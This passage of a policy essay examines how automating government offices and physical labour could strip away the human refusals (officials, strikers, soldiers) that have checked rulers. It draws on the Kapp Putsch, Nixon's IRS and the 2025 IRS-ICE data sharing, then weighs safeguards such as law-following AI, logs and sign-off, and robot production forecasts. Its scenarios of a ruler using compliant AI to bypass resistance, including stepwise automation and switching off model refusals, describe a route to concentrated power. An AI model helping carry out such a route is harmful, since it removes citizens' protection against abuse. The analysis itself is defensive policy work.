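The argument that killing is wasteful assumes that the ruler wants people's labour. Theodor Leutwein, the governor of German South West Africa (now Namibia), made this argument openly during the Herero uprising of 1904. He opposed destroying the Herero people partly because the colony needed them as cattle breeders and labourers. General Lothar von Trotha ordered their extermination anyway that October. Berlin withdrew the order in December, and the army put survivors into camps and used them as forced labour. Tens of thousands of Herero died in the war and the camps. The demand for labour gave officials a reason to keep the Herero alive, but it did little to protect them and did not bring them decent treatment.

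A simple calculation with invented figures shows how automation could remove that reason. Suppose a ruler cares only about money and receives $500 million a year from a city's workers. Ruling by terror alone halves this, because people flee, hide what they know or work badly. Police, courts and prisons avoid the loss but cost $100 million more than terror does.

| | People do the work | Machines do 95% of it |
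|---|---|---|
| Income from workers under policing and courts | $500 million | $25 million |
| Income from workers under terror | $250 million | $12.5 million |
| Income lost through terror | $250 million | $12.5 million |
| Extra cost of policing and courts | $100 million | $100 million |

While people do the work, the ruler gains $150 million a year by using police and courts rather than terror. Once machines do 95 per cent of the work, terror is cheaper by $87.5 million. Better surveillance would widen that gap if it made terror more precise, while cheap robot guards would narrow it by lowering the cost of prisons and policing.

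Most rulers care about more than money. They may have moral limits, fear foreign punishment or want to be admired. Human soldiers may still refuse to kill their own communities, and a ruler might leave people alone if they posed no threat. But one practical reason for restraint would be much weaker, even if the new machines were never used to arrest anyone.

The order of automation therefore affects how dangerous destructive machines are to the population. If weapons become autonomous while factories, farms and power lines still need workers, a ruler who kills widely damages the economy that supplies the weapons. This would protect people unevenly, because a ruler who needed only a few thousand technicians could house them in guarded compounds, treat them well and have little economic reason to protect anyone else.

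## What is lost if government offices are automated first?

Officials usually have to prepare an order before soldiers or police can refuse it. They look up names and addresses, write the legal justification, release the money and tell other departments. Any of them can object. A ruler who automates their work therefore removes people who might have stopped an illegal order well before it reached soldiers or police.

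### How officials resist

Officials can usually resist a ruler without defying him openly. They can ask for an order in writing, which makes a minister think about who might read it later, or they can request another legal opinion and wait. Some leak documents, testify to a court or resign and explain why. Sharp and Jenkins recount in *The Anti-Coup* that when French generals seized Algiers in April 1961 to stop France giving up Algeria, civil servants hid documents and let orders and files go missing.

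The expectation that officials will resist can be enough to deter a ruler or someone planning a coup. Sharp and Jenkins argue that coup plotters must be able to assume that the bureaucracy and the public will put up little resistance, and that they may not attempt a coup otherwise. Nobody can measure this effect well, because an order that a ruler never gives leaves no record. The known refusals come from cases where the ruler misjudged the officials or went ahead despite expecting resistance.

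A single clerk can expose an order by telling a newspaper, but stopping it usually takes more people. If ten of 200 clerks refuse to process a list, the other 190 can still process it, though slightly more slowly, unless one of the ten is the only person allowed to sign.

### Berlin, March 1920

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army, so the government ordered a brigade of the Freikorps, volunteer units of mostly former soldiers, to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz sent the brigade to Berlin instead. His ally Wolfgang Kapp, the head of a group of agricultural banks, declared himself chancellor on 13 March. Most army commanders wouldn't fight the rebels, so the president and most of the ministers fled.

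Arnold Brecht, a Chancellery official, stayed behind for a few hours. In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, Brecht (1966) recalls how bare the first decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp. He put all the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat. Later a man came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether Brecht would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that he had sworn an oath to the constitution, and left with the stamps.

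Other officials were just as unhelpful. Qualified people turned down posts in Kapp's cabinet. When Kapp asked the central bank for ten million marks, its officers refused because the request lacked an authorised signature. The ministries' undersecretaries had all declined to sign, and the bank's cashier wouldn't accept Kapp's own signature, even though Kapp's troops held the city.

Meanwhile up to 12 million workers joined a general strike, which the Social Democratic ministers had called as they fled. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity. Kapp threatened strikers with the death penalty, but this had no effect, and he gave up on 17 March. Sharp and Jenkins estimate that the rebels killed several hundred people.

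Brecht gives equal weight to the shallowness of the plot, the resistance of the workers and the loyalty of most senior ministry officials. He was one of those officials and may have been generous to them. Many other officials sympathised with Kapp and waited to see who would win, and in the eastern provinces the bureaucracy went along with him. The strike and the refusals happened at the same time, so nobody can say whether either would have been enough alone to defeat Kapp. The strike made Berlin almost impossible to live in, and the refusals left Kapp without money, ministers or a convincing way to issue decrees.

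### The tax commissioner and the enemies list

President Richard Nixon, unlike Kapp, had the legal right to give orders, which made it harder for officials to refuse him. His staff wanted to use the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, against his opponents. The IRS holds confidential records on nearly everyone with an income.

Randolph Thrower, the first IRS commissioner Nixon appointed, resisted White House pressure. The House Judiciary Committee's *Statement of Information* (1974) records his account that he threatened to resign in 1970 if the White House put John Caulfield, one of its security men, in charge of an enforcement branch. The White House dropped the idea. In January 1971, Thrower asked to see Nixon to warn him against political interference, failed to get a meeting, and resigned. According to Tax Notes, Nixon had already ordered his removal and wanted a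 successor who would "do what he's told".

On 11 September 1972 President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave IRS Commissioner Johnnie Walters a list of more than 570 people who worked for or donated to George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election, and asked the IRS to investigate them. Walters said this would be disastrous for the IRS and the administration. He took the list to his superior, Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked the list in his office safe.

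Two weeks later Dean telephoned to ask whether the IRS could at least look into 50, 60 or 70 of the names. Walters spoke to Shultz, and they again agreed to do nothing. In July 1973 Walters gave the list to a congressional committee. Its staff found no evidence that White House pressure had led the IRS to screen the tax returns of anyone on the list.

Nixon was furious, and told his aides that he wanted Walters gone after the election, along with everyone hired under earlier presidents. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, said the White House had held back from mass dismissals before because it worried about finding replacements, but could now leave the posts empty. Walters did leave in 1973, but the wider purge didn't go as planned, and the next commissioner, Donald Alexander, was just as independent. If AI could have processed the country's tax returns, the White House would not have had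 to worry about replacing the people it dismissed.

### 7.3 million addresses

The IRS faced a much larger request in 2025. Soon after President Donald Trump took office, his administration pressed the agency to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people to deport. ProPublica reports that the agency's acting chief lawyer refused, and that the administration replaced him with Andrew De Mello, whom it considered more willing. In April the Treasury and Homeland Security secretaries signed an agreement to share data. Fortune (2025) reports that the acting head of the IRS, Melanie Krause, learned of the agreement from television and resigned.

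In June De Mello also refused ICE's request for the addresses of 7.3 million taxpayers. The agreement required a written assurance that each was under criminal investigation. Two days later the administration forced De Mello out, according to people familiar with the dispute.

Earlier requests from law enforcement had rarely covered more than a dozen people. If an official spent ten minutes checking each of 7.3 million names, the work would take about 600 years at 2,000 hours a year. Requests on that scale are practical only if nobody checks them individually, and IRS engineers were already designing a program to make this possible:

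1. Homeland Security sends a spreadsheet with each person's name, an old address and the criminal law that ICE says it is investigating under.
2. The program rejects any entry with missing information.
3. It matches the others to tax files.
4. It returns a spreadsheet with the latest address for each match.

The program could not check whether a criminal investigation really existed, a question De Mello had raised. Several IRS engineers and lawyers avoided the project because an official who unlawfully discloses tax information can go to prison for five years, a threat that does not deter a program.

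That summer ICE requested 1.28 million records, and the IRS shared 47,289 addresses. FedScoop reports that a federal judge found in February 2026 that 42,695 of these disclosures broke the law because the IRS hadn't confirmed that ICE had supplied an address for the taxpayer. The IRS had relied on a computerised matching system, according to *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says* (Farrell, 2026), but it isn't clear whether this was the program in the leaked design. The judge had already blocked further sharing in November 2025. An appeals court upheld the block in September 2026, according to *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026).

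The officials' refusals slowed the transfer and their leaks made it public, but it took a court to stop it. Those who objected lost their jobs or left. As of March 2026, nobody had lost a job for sharing the data, according to Fortune (2026).

### When officials obey or obstruct

Bureaucracies have also carried out terrible orders. After Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940, nearly all Dutch civil servants filled in forms stating whether they were Jewish. Municipal officials then registered the rest of the Jewish population, and the occupiers used such records to find people to deport. They murdered about three quarters of the country's 140,000 Jews. Much of the work that made this possible was clerical, and clerks could do it without meeting the victims.

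Even the officials who stopped Kapp might not have stopped a ruler with a better legal claim. Brecht points out that Kapp rebelled against the constitutional president, whereas in 1933 the president appointed Hitler chancellor. Most ministry officials supported the president both times. Hitler's government dismissed Brecht within days of taking office.

The IRS also gave Nixon's staff some of what they wanted. An assistant commissioner gave Caulfield confidential information about the tax audits of John Wayne and other entertainers. Thrower oversaw a secret group that collected information on political organisations. Time's *More Evidence* reports that by September 1970 the group had files on 1,025 organisations and 4,300 people, and that eight organisations lost their tax exemptions as a result. According to the Church Committee, which investigated abuses by intelligence agencies, the group's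 list eventually grew to about 8,000 people and 3,000 organisations, including the American Library Association. Alexander abolished the group in 1973. Walters protected the people on Dean's list, but Feinsilber's *Investigation Indicates IRS Resisted Political Pressure* notes that he didn't report the pressure to the Justice Department.

Officials can also use delay and refusal to deny people their rights. In the 1950s and 1960s, voter registrars in the American South defied federal law by losing forms, shortening office hours and setting impossible tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Elected leaders may sincerely believe that any resistance they meet is obstruction of this kind. Dean complained that the IRS met sensitive requests with "resistance, delay", and Trump's White House says that voters chose mass deportation. Automation will appeal to many honest governments because it would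 remove obstruction, but it would also remove justified refusals.

### From 200 officials to five

Suppose a president wants to freeze the bank accounts of 50,000 people who donated to an opposition party.

| Task | Officials needed today | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Match donors to tax and bank records | 60 | 1 |
| Write a legal justification | 15 | 1 |
| Check names and correct errors | 70 | 0 |
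| Instruct banks and answer their questions | 40 | 1 |
| Approve and supervise | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 5 |

The government could reach the second column gradually:

1. It links its databases, so that one office no longer has to ask another for records.
2. AI starts to draft and check the work, while officials approve it.
3. The government stops replacing officials who leave. Those who remain handle only unusual cases and never see the rest.
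4. The president's staff gain the right to instruct the system directly.
5. If one of the remaining officials objects, the staff remove that person's access and the work continues.

Everything up to the president's direct access could be an honest attempt to save money and serve the public faster.

Now suppose that each official has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the order, whatever the others do. The chance that all n officials keep quiet is:

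chance of secrecy = 0.98ⁿ

With 200 officials it is 1.8 per cent, and with five it is 90 per cent. This also affects whether the president gives the order at all. If a secret success is worth G to the president and exposure costs C, a president who cares about nothing else will go ahead when:

chance of secrecy × G > chance of exposure × C

With 200 officials, the gain must be about 56 times the loss from exposure, but with five it only has to be about a tenth of that loss.

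Real officials influence one another, and everyone in a frightened office may stay silent. But the president can choose the five for their loyalty. If each has a 0.2 per cent chance of speaking out, the chance of secrecy rises to 99 per cent. The donors would notice that their accounts were frozen, but the government might keep secret how it had chosen them.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the president goes ahead, and judges under pressure allow it. Mass resignation might have paralysed a government that had no AI to replace its officials, but here it would clear posts that the president already wanted to fill with AI.

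Governments may shed officials even without machines to replace them. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026), from the Treasury inspector who oversees the IRS, counts 31,273 departures from the IRS in about a year, roughly 30 per cent of its workforce. Many took payments or early retirement, so the figure is a poor measure of how many left in protest. But departures on this scale do suggest that fear of losing staff restrains some governments less than it restrained Nixon's.

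Automation also removes witnesses. Most of what the public knows about the events in Berlin and at the IRS comes from people who took part, including Brecht in his memoirs, Walters in his handwritten notes and sworn statements, and the engineers who spoke to ProPublica. If software had done their work, investigators would have needed access to its records, which the government would probably have controlled.

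A usurper would gain even more from automation. Sharp and Jenkins observe that occupying a school doesn't give anyone control of education unless the teachers and pupils cooperate. But someone who captured an automated ministry and its passwords could run it without the cooperation of officials. An official could still copy Brecht by leaving with the access keys, if any official held them.

### How far have governments gone?

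No government is known to have automated a ministry to this extent. Governments' best-known consequential uses of AI in 2026 are military. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites reports that the United States used Claude in its raid on Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro and in the war on Iran. It also says that a recent executive order gives parts of the American government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

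AI's role in civilian decisions about tax, benefits and policing is harder to establish. Forethought suggests that watchdogs request contracts and usage logs under freedom of information laws, which would help outsiders see how AI is being used.

Governments can remove officials from important decisions without advanced AI. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared benefit claims with tax records, using a crude method that spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year. It wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, and staff had largely stopped checking the results before the demands went out. The IRS program also did little more than match entries in spreadsheets. More capable AI would also remove officials from work that still needs judgement, such as writing the legal justification or answering a bank's objections.

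### Could machines refuse illegal orders?

If officials' refusals are worth keeping, they could be built into the machines. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", meaning AI agents that refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people instructing them. They base this on the law governing human agents, who remain responsible for obeying the law while working for somebody else.

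Threats of punishment might not make an AI system obey the law. A court could order its owner to modify it or shut it down, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that such sanctions are hard to design. An AI system that treated the law as binding in itself should in theory comply even when nobody could punish it. It would also be more consistent than 200 officials, who differ in courage and ambition.

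The proposal depends on the law being clear and reasonably just. The IRS dispute shows how unclear it can be. One judge ruled in May 2025 that the data-sharing agreement was lawful, and another later counted 42,695 violations. The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing* quotes an opinion under which addresses alone get no special protection. A law-following system could have reached either judge's conclusion. It might do better to stop and wait for a court whenever an order of doubtful legality would affect thousands of people. But if a country's laws required officials to register a persecuted minority, the system would do so more efficiently than the Dutch clerks did.

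AI companies already build some refusals into their models. Forethought suggests at least forbidding models to help overthrow the constitutional order, but admits that it is hard to define this limit without making them refuse legitimate work. Companies also decide whose instructions take priority. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a published "chain of command" that ranks the platform running the model first, then the developer using it, then the ordinary user. If a ministry ran its own copy of a model, the ministry's leaders could put themselves at the top of that chain.

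Buying from several suppliers helps only if the rules stop the ruler from using whichever system agrees. Suppose four suppliers' systems each have a 50 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order, independently of one another. If the ruler may use any system that agrees, the order is blocked only when all four refuse, which happens 6 per cent of the time. If all four must agree, the order is blocked whenever at least one refuses, which happens 94 per cent of the time.

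Complete logs could replace some of the lost witnesses. Forethought notes that AI systems create records automatically. It proposes that American law treat these as federal records and that software alert courts or congressional committees to suspicious activity. But suppliers often can't monitor the government, because many contracts forbid them to keep any data. Logs also tend to help only after the damage is done. The judge could give an exact count of the unlawful IRS disclosures, but only months after ICE had received the addresses.

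Requiring human sign-off keeps at least one person in the process who can refuse, but that person needs time to decide. An official who had to approve 50,000 frozen accounts in an eight-hour day would have about half a second for each. The next step must also be impossible without the approval. Kapp's missing signature mattered because a cashier refused to pay without it.

All these safeguards have an off switch:

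| Safeguard | Who could switch it off | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| AI trained to follow the law | The developer, or a government that trains its own model | A statute, with tests by outside bodies |
| Refusals built into a model | The supplier under pressure, or a ministry that changes supplier | The same minimum rules for every supplier |
| Several suppliers | Whoever awards the contracts | A legal requirement that their systems agree |
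| Logs | The ministry, by deleting or classifying them | Live copies held by a court or legislature |
| Human sign-off | Whoever can dismiss the person signing | A signatory from another branch, such as a judge |

The safeguards are weakest where the ruler controls both the AI system and the means of turning them off. Presidents could also dismiss officials such as Thrower and De Mello. But Walters, who replaced Thrower, refused too, and De Mello had replaced a lawyer who refused, so each president had to look more than once for somebody compliant. A government that removes a refusal from its software can apply the change to every copy at once.

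### Could soldiers and manual workers still stop a ruler?

If AI had automated only offices, a general strike could still cut off a capital's water and power, and AI could not physically restart the pumps. Soldiers could also still refuse to shoot. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, large crowds and military commanders' refusal to attack the Russian parliament were enough to defeat an attempted coup, even though, according to Sharp and Jenkins, most workers ignored a call for a general strike.

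An automated government would be better prepared for such a confrontation than Kapp was. It could pay its troops, issue decrees that looked genuine, search messages for the names of strike organisers and freeze their money. In the earlier example, a strike by power-line crews cost $60 million a week for the 30 weeks needed to replace them, a total of $1,800 million. If the government froze the crews' savings and they had to return to work after two weeks, their leverage would fall to $120 million, even though no machine could do their jobs.

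Strikes and mutinies also work poorly against abuses that affect relatively few people. Workers lose wages and soldiers risk prison, so they are unlikely to act over a politically motivated tax audit, even if they hear about it. Officials could stop such abuses quietly by refusing to do the work. Power-line crews and infantry battalions had no part in matching addresses for ICE, so they could not have stopped it that way.

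## How long will the gap last?

Four steps remain before robots can automate a broad range of physical work cheaply. Engineers have to train AI to control robots in varied work, and design machines for the tasks that today's robot bodies can't do or soon wear out doing. Companies then have to manufacture those machines by the million, and get customers to adopt them and regulators and workers to accept them. Forecasters who disagree about how long the gap will last usually disagree about which step will take longest.

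The delays can overlap. Suppose, using invented figures, that control takes five years, design four, manufacturing six and adoption five. If each begins only when the previous one ends, the total is 20 years, but if all four start at the same time, it is six. The real total should fall between these, because a company can build one factory before its robots are good enough to sell, but few companies would risk building a hundred.

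The length of the gap also depends on when AI takes over office work, so a date for robots alone is not enough to predict it.

### When does the gap begin?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

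Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given a speed-up this large by November less than a 4 per cent chance. Such a surprise is a good reason to revise a forecast, but also a reason to distrust precise dates from the same model.

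The update gives no date for robots. If AI can do all office work two years sooner and robots arrive when they would have anyway, the gap grows by two years. It shrinks only if the same AI makes robots arrive more than two years sooner.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are less sure that AI is close to taking over open-ended work. They see a widening difference between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on long, messy ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the gap may begin later than Lifland and colleagues expect, which would give robots more time to catch up.

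### Learning to control robots

Ken Goldberg considers control the main obstacle. He told The Robot Report in September 2025 that humanoids able to perform surgery or work as butlers would not arrive within ten years. He also expects skilled trades to be safe from automation for a long time. His main reason was that movement data was scarce, but companies have since begun to reduce the shortage. Rodney Brooks thinks a lack of touch data will keep humanoids from matching human workers at manual tasks for decades.

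Binder expects almost no delay at this stage, because an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot. But Binder also says that current systems are not close to that level. Goldberg and Brooks are judging today's training methods, while Binder is describing a future AI. The two views would conflict most sharply if that AI arrived within a few years and still couldn't do physical work such as plumbing a bathroom.

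Cotra expects physical skills to arrive the way office skills did. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but broad training then produced coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, 112 forecasters gave a 74 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot costing under $20,000 and able to learn new tasks from video would be commercially available before 2030. Such a robot could still be too slow or unreliable to replace a worker.

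### Designing bodies that last

Lee worries more about whether the machines will be cheap and durable enough. One of his examples is Starship's delivery robots, which need no hands. They are boxes on wheels that carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. When Lee saw them six years earlier, they seemed to work well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects that repairs and thin profits held them back.

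Robot hardware also improves more slowly than AI does. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Over six years, those rates would make AI about 512 times as efficient (8 times from computing power and 64 times from algorithms) and robots 3 to 64 times as efficient.

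The research firm Omdia still considers dexterous hands with a sense of touch the main obstacle to large-scale use of humanoid robots, according to 凤凰网's *Omdia：人形机器人2031年出货量超112万台* (2026). Lee expects companies to avoid the problem by having specialised machines do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and people do the rest. In that case most physical work could be automated long before the last few per cent, and the gap would have no clear end.

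### From 20,000 robots a year to 10 million

Once a robot is good enough, factories still have to make it. If output grows by the same factor each year, the wait is:

years = ln(target output ÷ current output) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The first row below starts near the industry's 2025 output of about 16,000 humanoids, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. The second starts from a rough estimate for 2026. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that companies shipped over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. Another quarter at that pace would bring the year's total to about 54,000.

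| Current output per year | Years to 10 million if output doubles yearly | If it triples | If it quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 54,000 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The 2026 figure is reasonably well supported. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) separately counts more than 19,000 Chinese humanoids in the first half of the year, which implies about 24,400 worldwide. The counts in DIGITIMES imply about 22,000 for the same period. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000.

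Robot output doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. Denain and Rivière don't expect this to last. Growth is easy from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. The newest growth has come largely from shops, theme parks and other public places, according to DIGITIMES.

Omdia forecasts 1.12 million humanoids in 2031, up from 15,000 in 2025, which is growth of 105 per cent a year. At that rate, the 2026 figure would be about 31,000, and the industry passed that number by September. From 54,000 in 2026, growth of 83 per cent a year would be enough to reach Omdia's figure for 2031.

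### Gearboxes and factories

A projected growth rate holds only if suppliers can keep up. Denain and Rivière compared the parts in a humanoid with world production of each part. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The tightest limit is reducers, gearboxes that turn a small motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year, and a typical humanoid uses six planetary and four cycloidal. Either type would run out at 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any.

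If humanoid output tripled every year from 54,000, the industry would hit that ceiling in about two years. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 times today's supply of both types of reducer, and more elaborate hands would require even more gears. But reducers don't require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip making, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase supply 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

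They also estimate that making 10 million robots a year would require factories with about 110 million square feet of floor space, 20 times that of Tesla's Texas plant. Building the factories would take roughly 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. China can build such a factory in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months.

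In their main scenario, robots become very useful and demand surges at the end of 2027, when the industry is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Reaching 10 million would require output to grow about 3.7-fold every year for three years. Such growth has happened before in an economy reorganised for war. During the Second World War, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year and output of tanks grew 4.5-fold.

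Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is much more optimistic about converting car plants. Factories make about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in all. If half that capacity could go into 80-kilogram robots, it would produce about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion and thinks possible in under five years. But weight is a poor measure of what limits production, because car plants have plenty of steel but hardly any of the small reducers that a robot's joints need. Without converted car plants, Todd calculates, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year.

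Billions of people do physical jobs, so even making 10 million robots a year would not automate most physical work right away. If each robot worked around the clock at a person's pace, one year's output would do the work of 42 million people on 40-hour weeks. If robots lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 50 million and do the work of 210 million people.

### What faster design would change

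AI could greatly shorten the design work, but some steps take time no matter how good the plans are. The durations below are invented, except for the factory's nine months, which is the time Denain and Rivière give for a fast Chinese project.

| Step | Months now | Months if AI designs ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Design the robot and its production line | 24 | 2.4 |
| Run prototypes until they wear out | 12 | 12 |
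| Build and equip the factory | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 45 | 23.4 |

Making design ten times faster cuts the total time by slightly less than half. Speeding it up further could save at most another 2.4 months. AI might predict some wear from simulations, but engineers would still want to see a knee joint survive a year of work before ordering a million of them.

Better design could do more by reducing what the factory needs. If each humanoid used half as many of both types of scarce reducer, suppliers could immediately support twice as many humanoids without a new gearbox plant. Designers could also replace humanoids with simpler robots for jobs that need only wheels and one arm. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from a technical series by Binder, adds that factories designed to run without human workers would need less equipment and fewer services, such as staff lunches.

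Todd guesses that a scale-up managed by superintelligent AI could be 2 to 10 times faster than any in history, which would shorten the 17 years of doubling to between 1.7 and 8.5 years. To reach the lower figure, output would have to double about every five weeks, much less time than it takes to build a factory. That would be possible only if manufacturers had already built most of the capacity or could use somebody else's.

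### When robots build more robots

Eventually robots could make the parts, machines and factories for more robots. The useful measure is then how long the stock of robots and other automated machinery takes to double. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate by two methods that the first doubling after full automation would take about a year.

The first estimate starts with what factories already produce. In 2022, American manufacturers had about $2.10 of buildings and equipment for every $1 of value they added that year. If all that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Cheap AI labour might make the equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

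The second asks how soon a humanoid could pay for its own construction:

1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot works three times the hours and, with good AI direction, twice as productively, so its work is worth $240,000.
3. At a cost of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.
4. New factories and rushed construction cost extra, which lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years.
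5. Free AI labour could halve the cost of making the robot, bringing the estimate back to about a year.

Both calculations use today's machines but assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies, so they leave out the delay that worries Goldberg. Davidson and Hadshar are also less definite than a single figure suggests, since their appendix ends by putting the first doublings at "a few years".

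They expect physical automation to start after cognitive automation because physical tasks are more varied, data on them is expensive, and friction and breakages complicate the work. They also expect it to spread more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training finishes, but it would need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

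Growth should then speed up as robots get cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the 500-fold increase from 20,000 to 10 million takes about 5.2 years instead of nine. They suggest that, at the limit of very advanced technology, the number of robots might one day double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats do.

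### Binder's model of a robot economy

Binder asks the same question of the whole economy, where a shortage of steel or electricity could hold back robot factories. The calculation uses the American input-output tables behind Binder's estimate of how much industrial work needs hands, and works roughly as follows:

1. Take the tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and add how much equipment each industry owns.
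2. Replace every worker with robots and computer chips, and add their cost to each industry's purchases.
3. Keep every production method as it was in 2017.
4. Put all output back into building more mines, power stations, factories and robots.
5. Find the mix of industries that lets the whole system grow fastest without any industry running out of supplies.

The system in step 5 grows at a constant rate g, so its output doubles every (ln 2) ÷ g years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* gives a rate of 0.56 a year if equipment runs for its present hours, so output doubles every 15 months. If equipment runs around the clock, the rate is 0.79 and output doubles in under 11 months.

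Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth, with too few makers of machine tools. A second calculation therefore starts from the real economy, keeps people's consumption at its present level, and finds the fastest route to the new mix. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the essential industries to expand. When the calculation includes construction time and some growth in consumption, their output doubles in four to five years in the most plausible cases. In one of these cases, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. If equipment runs around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

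The estimated doubling time is sensitive to some assumptions. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts it at just over two years if robots and chips cost ten times as much, up from 15 months, though Binder writes that this would not slow growth significantly. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several-fold, and replacing fossil fuels at today's prices would also bring the doubling time closer to two years. A reader of the series argued that advanced chip production would be the real bottleneck. Binder doubted this because chips make up a small share of the equipment needed, but had not studied the question in detail.

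The economists Jones and Tonetti raise a broader objection. In their growth model every task is essential, so even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output limited by the rest. Binder answers that if people had to keep doing one task in 20, they could move to it from the other 19, and output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Both arguments can be correct, since a limit exists but may be far away. It would be nearer if the remaining task took years to learn, because redundant accountants, for example, couldn't quickly retrain as lift engineers.

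The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that runaway growth depends on a knife-edge, because growth slows if doubling the capital stock even slightly less than doubles output. Suppose output rises with capital to the power 0.9, so that twice the capital yields 1.87 times the output. By the time capital had grown tenfold, its growth rate would have fallen by about a fifth. That slowdown would matter greatly over a century but would add little to a gap that ended after the first few doublings.

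A more serious limitation for dating the gap is that Binder's calculation begins only when AI can do every remote job. Binder says nobody knows whether that will be in 2030 or 2050. If AI took over most office work years earlier but still couldn't control machinery, those years would be part of the gap, but the calculation would leave them out.

### Offices are slow to adopt AI too

Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. In medicine, for example, AI might find drugs sooner, but testing them in clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a faster method. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of them, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which were also transformative.

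Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. That is reasonable for predicting when an industrial explosion will happen, but not for estimating the length of the gap, which may be only a few years.

Slow adoption delays the start of the gap as well as its end. If offices take eight years to adopt AI that is good enough and factories take ten years to adopt robots, adoption lengthens the gap by only two years. If ministries resisted longer than factories, the gap would shrink. Robots probably face more obstacles, since each one costs money, needs space and can injure somebody. But a government may have to pass a law before it lets software decide who receives a pension, while a factory owner can buy robots without a new law.

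Forecasts of how many humanoid robots households will buy differ widely. The 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected 3.47 million humanoids to be sold for domestic tasks before 2031. 凤凰网 reports that consumers account for under 1 per cent of the market Omdia tracks, and that Omdia doesn't expect this share to change much in the next few years. If sales grew steadily along Omdia's path, they would total about a million from 2025 to 2030, and consumers would have bought around 10,000 of those, less than one three-hundredth of the Metaculus forecast.

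### A much stricter milestone

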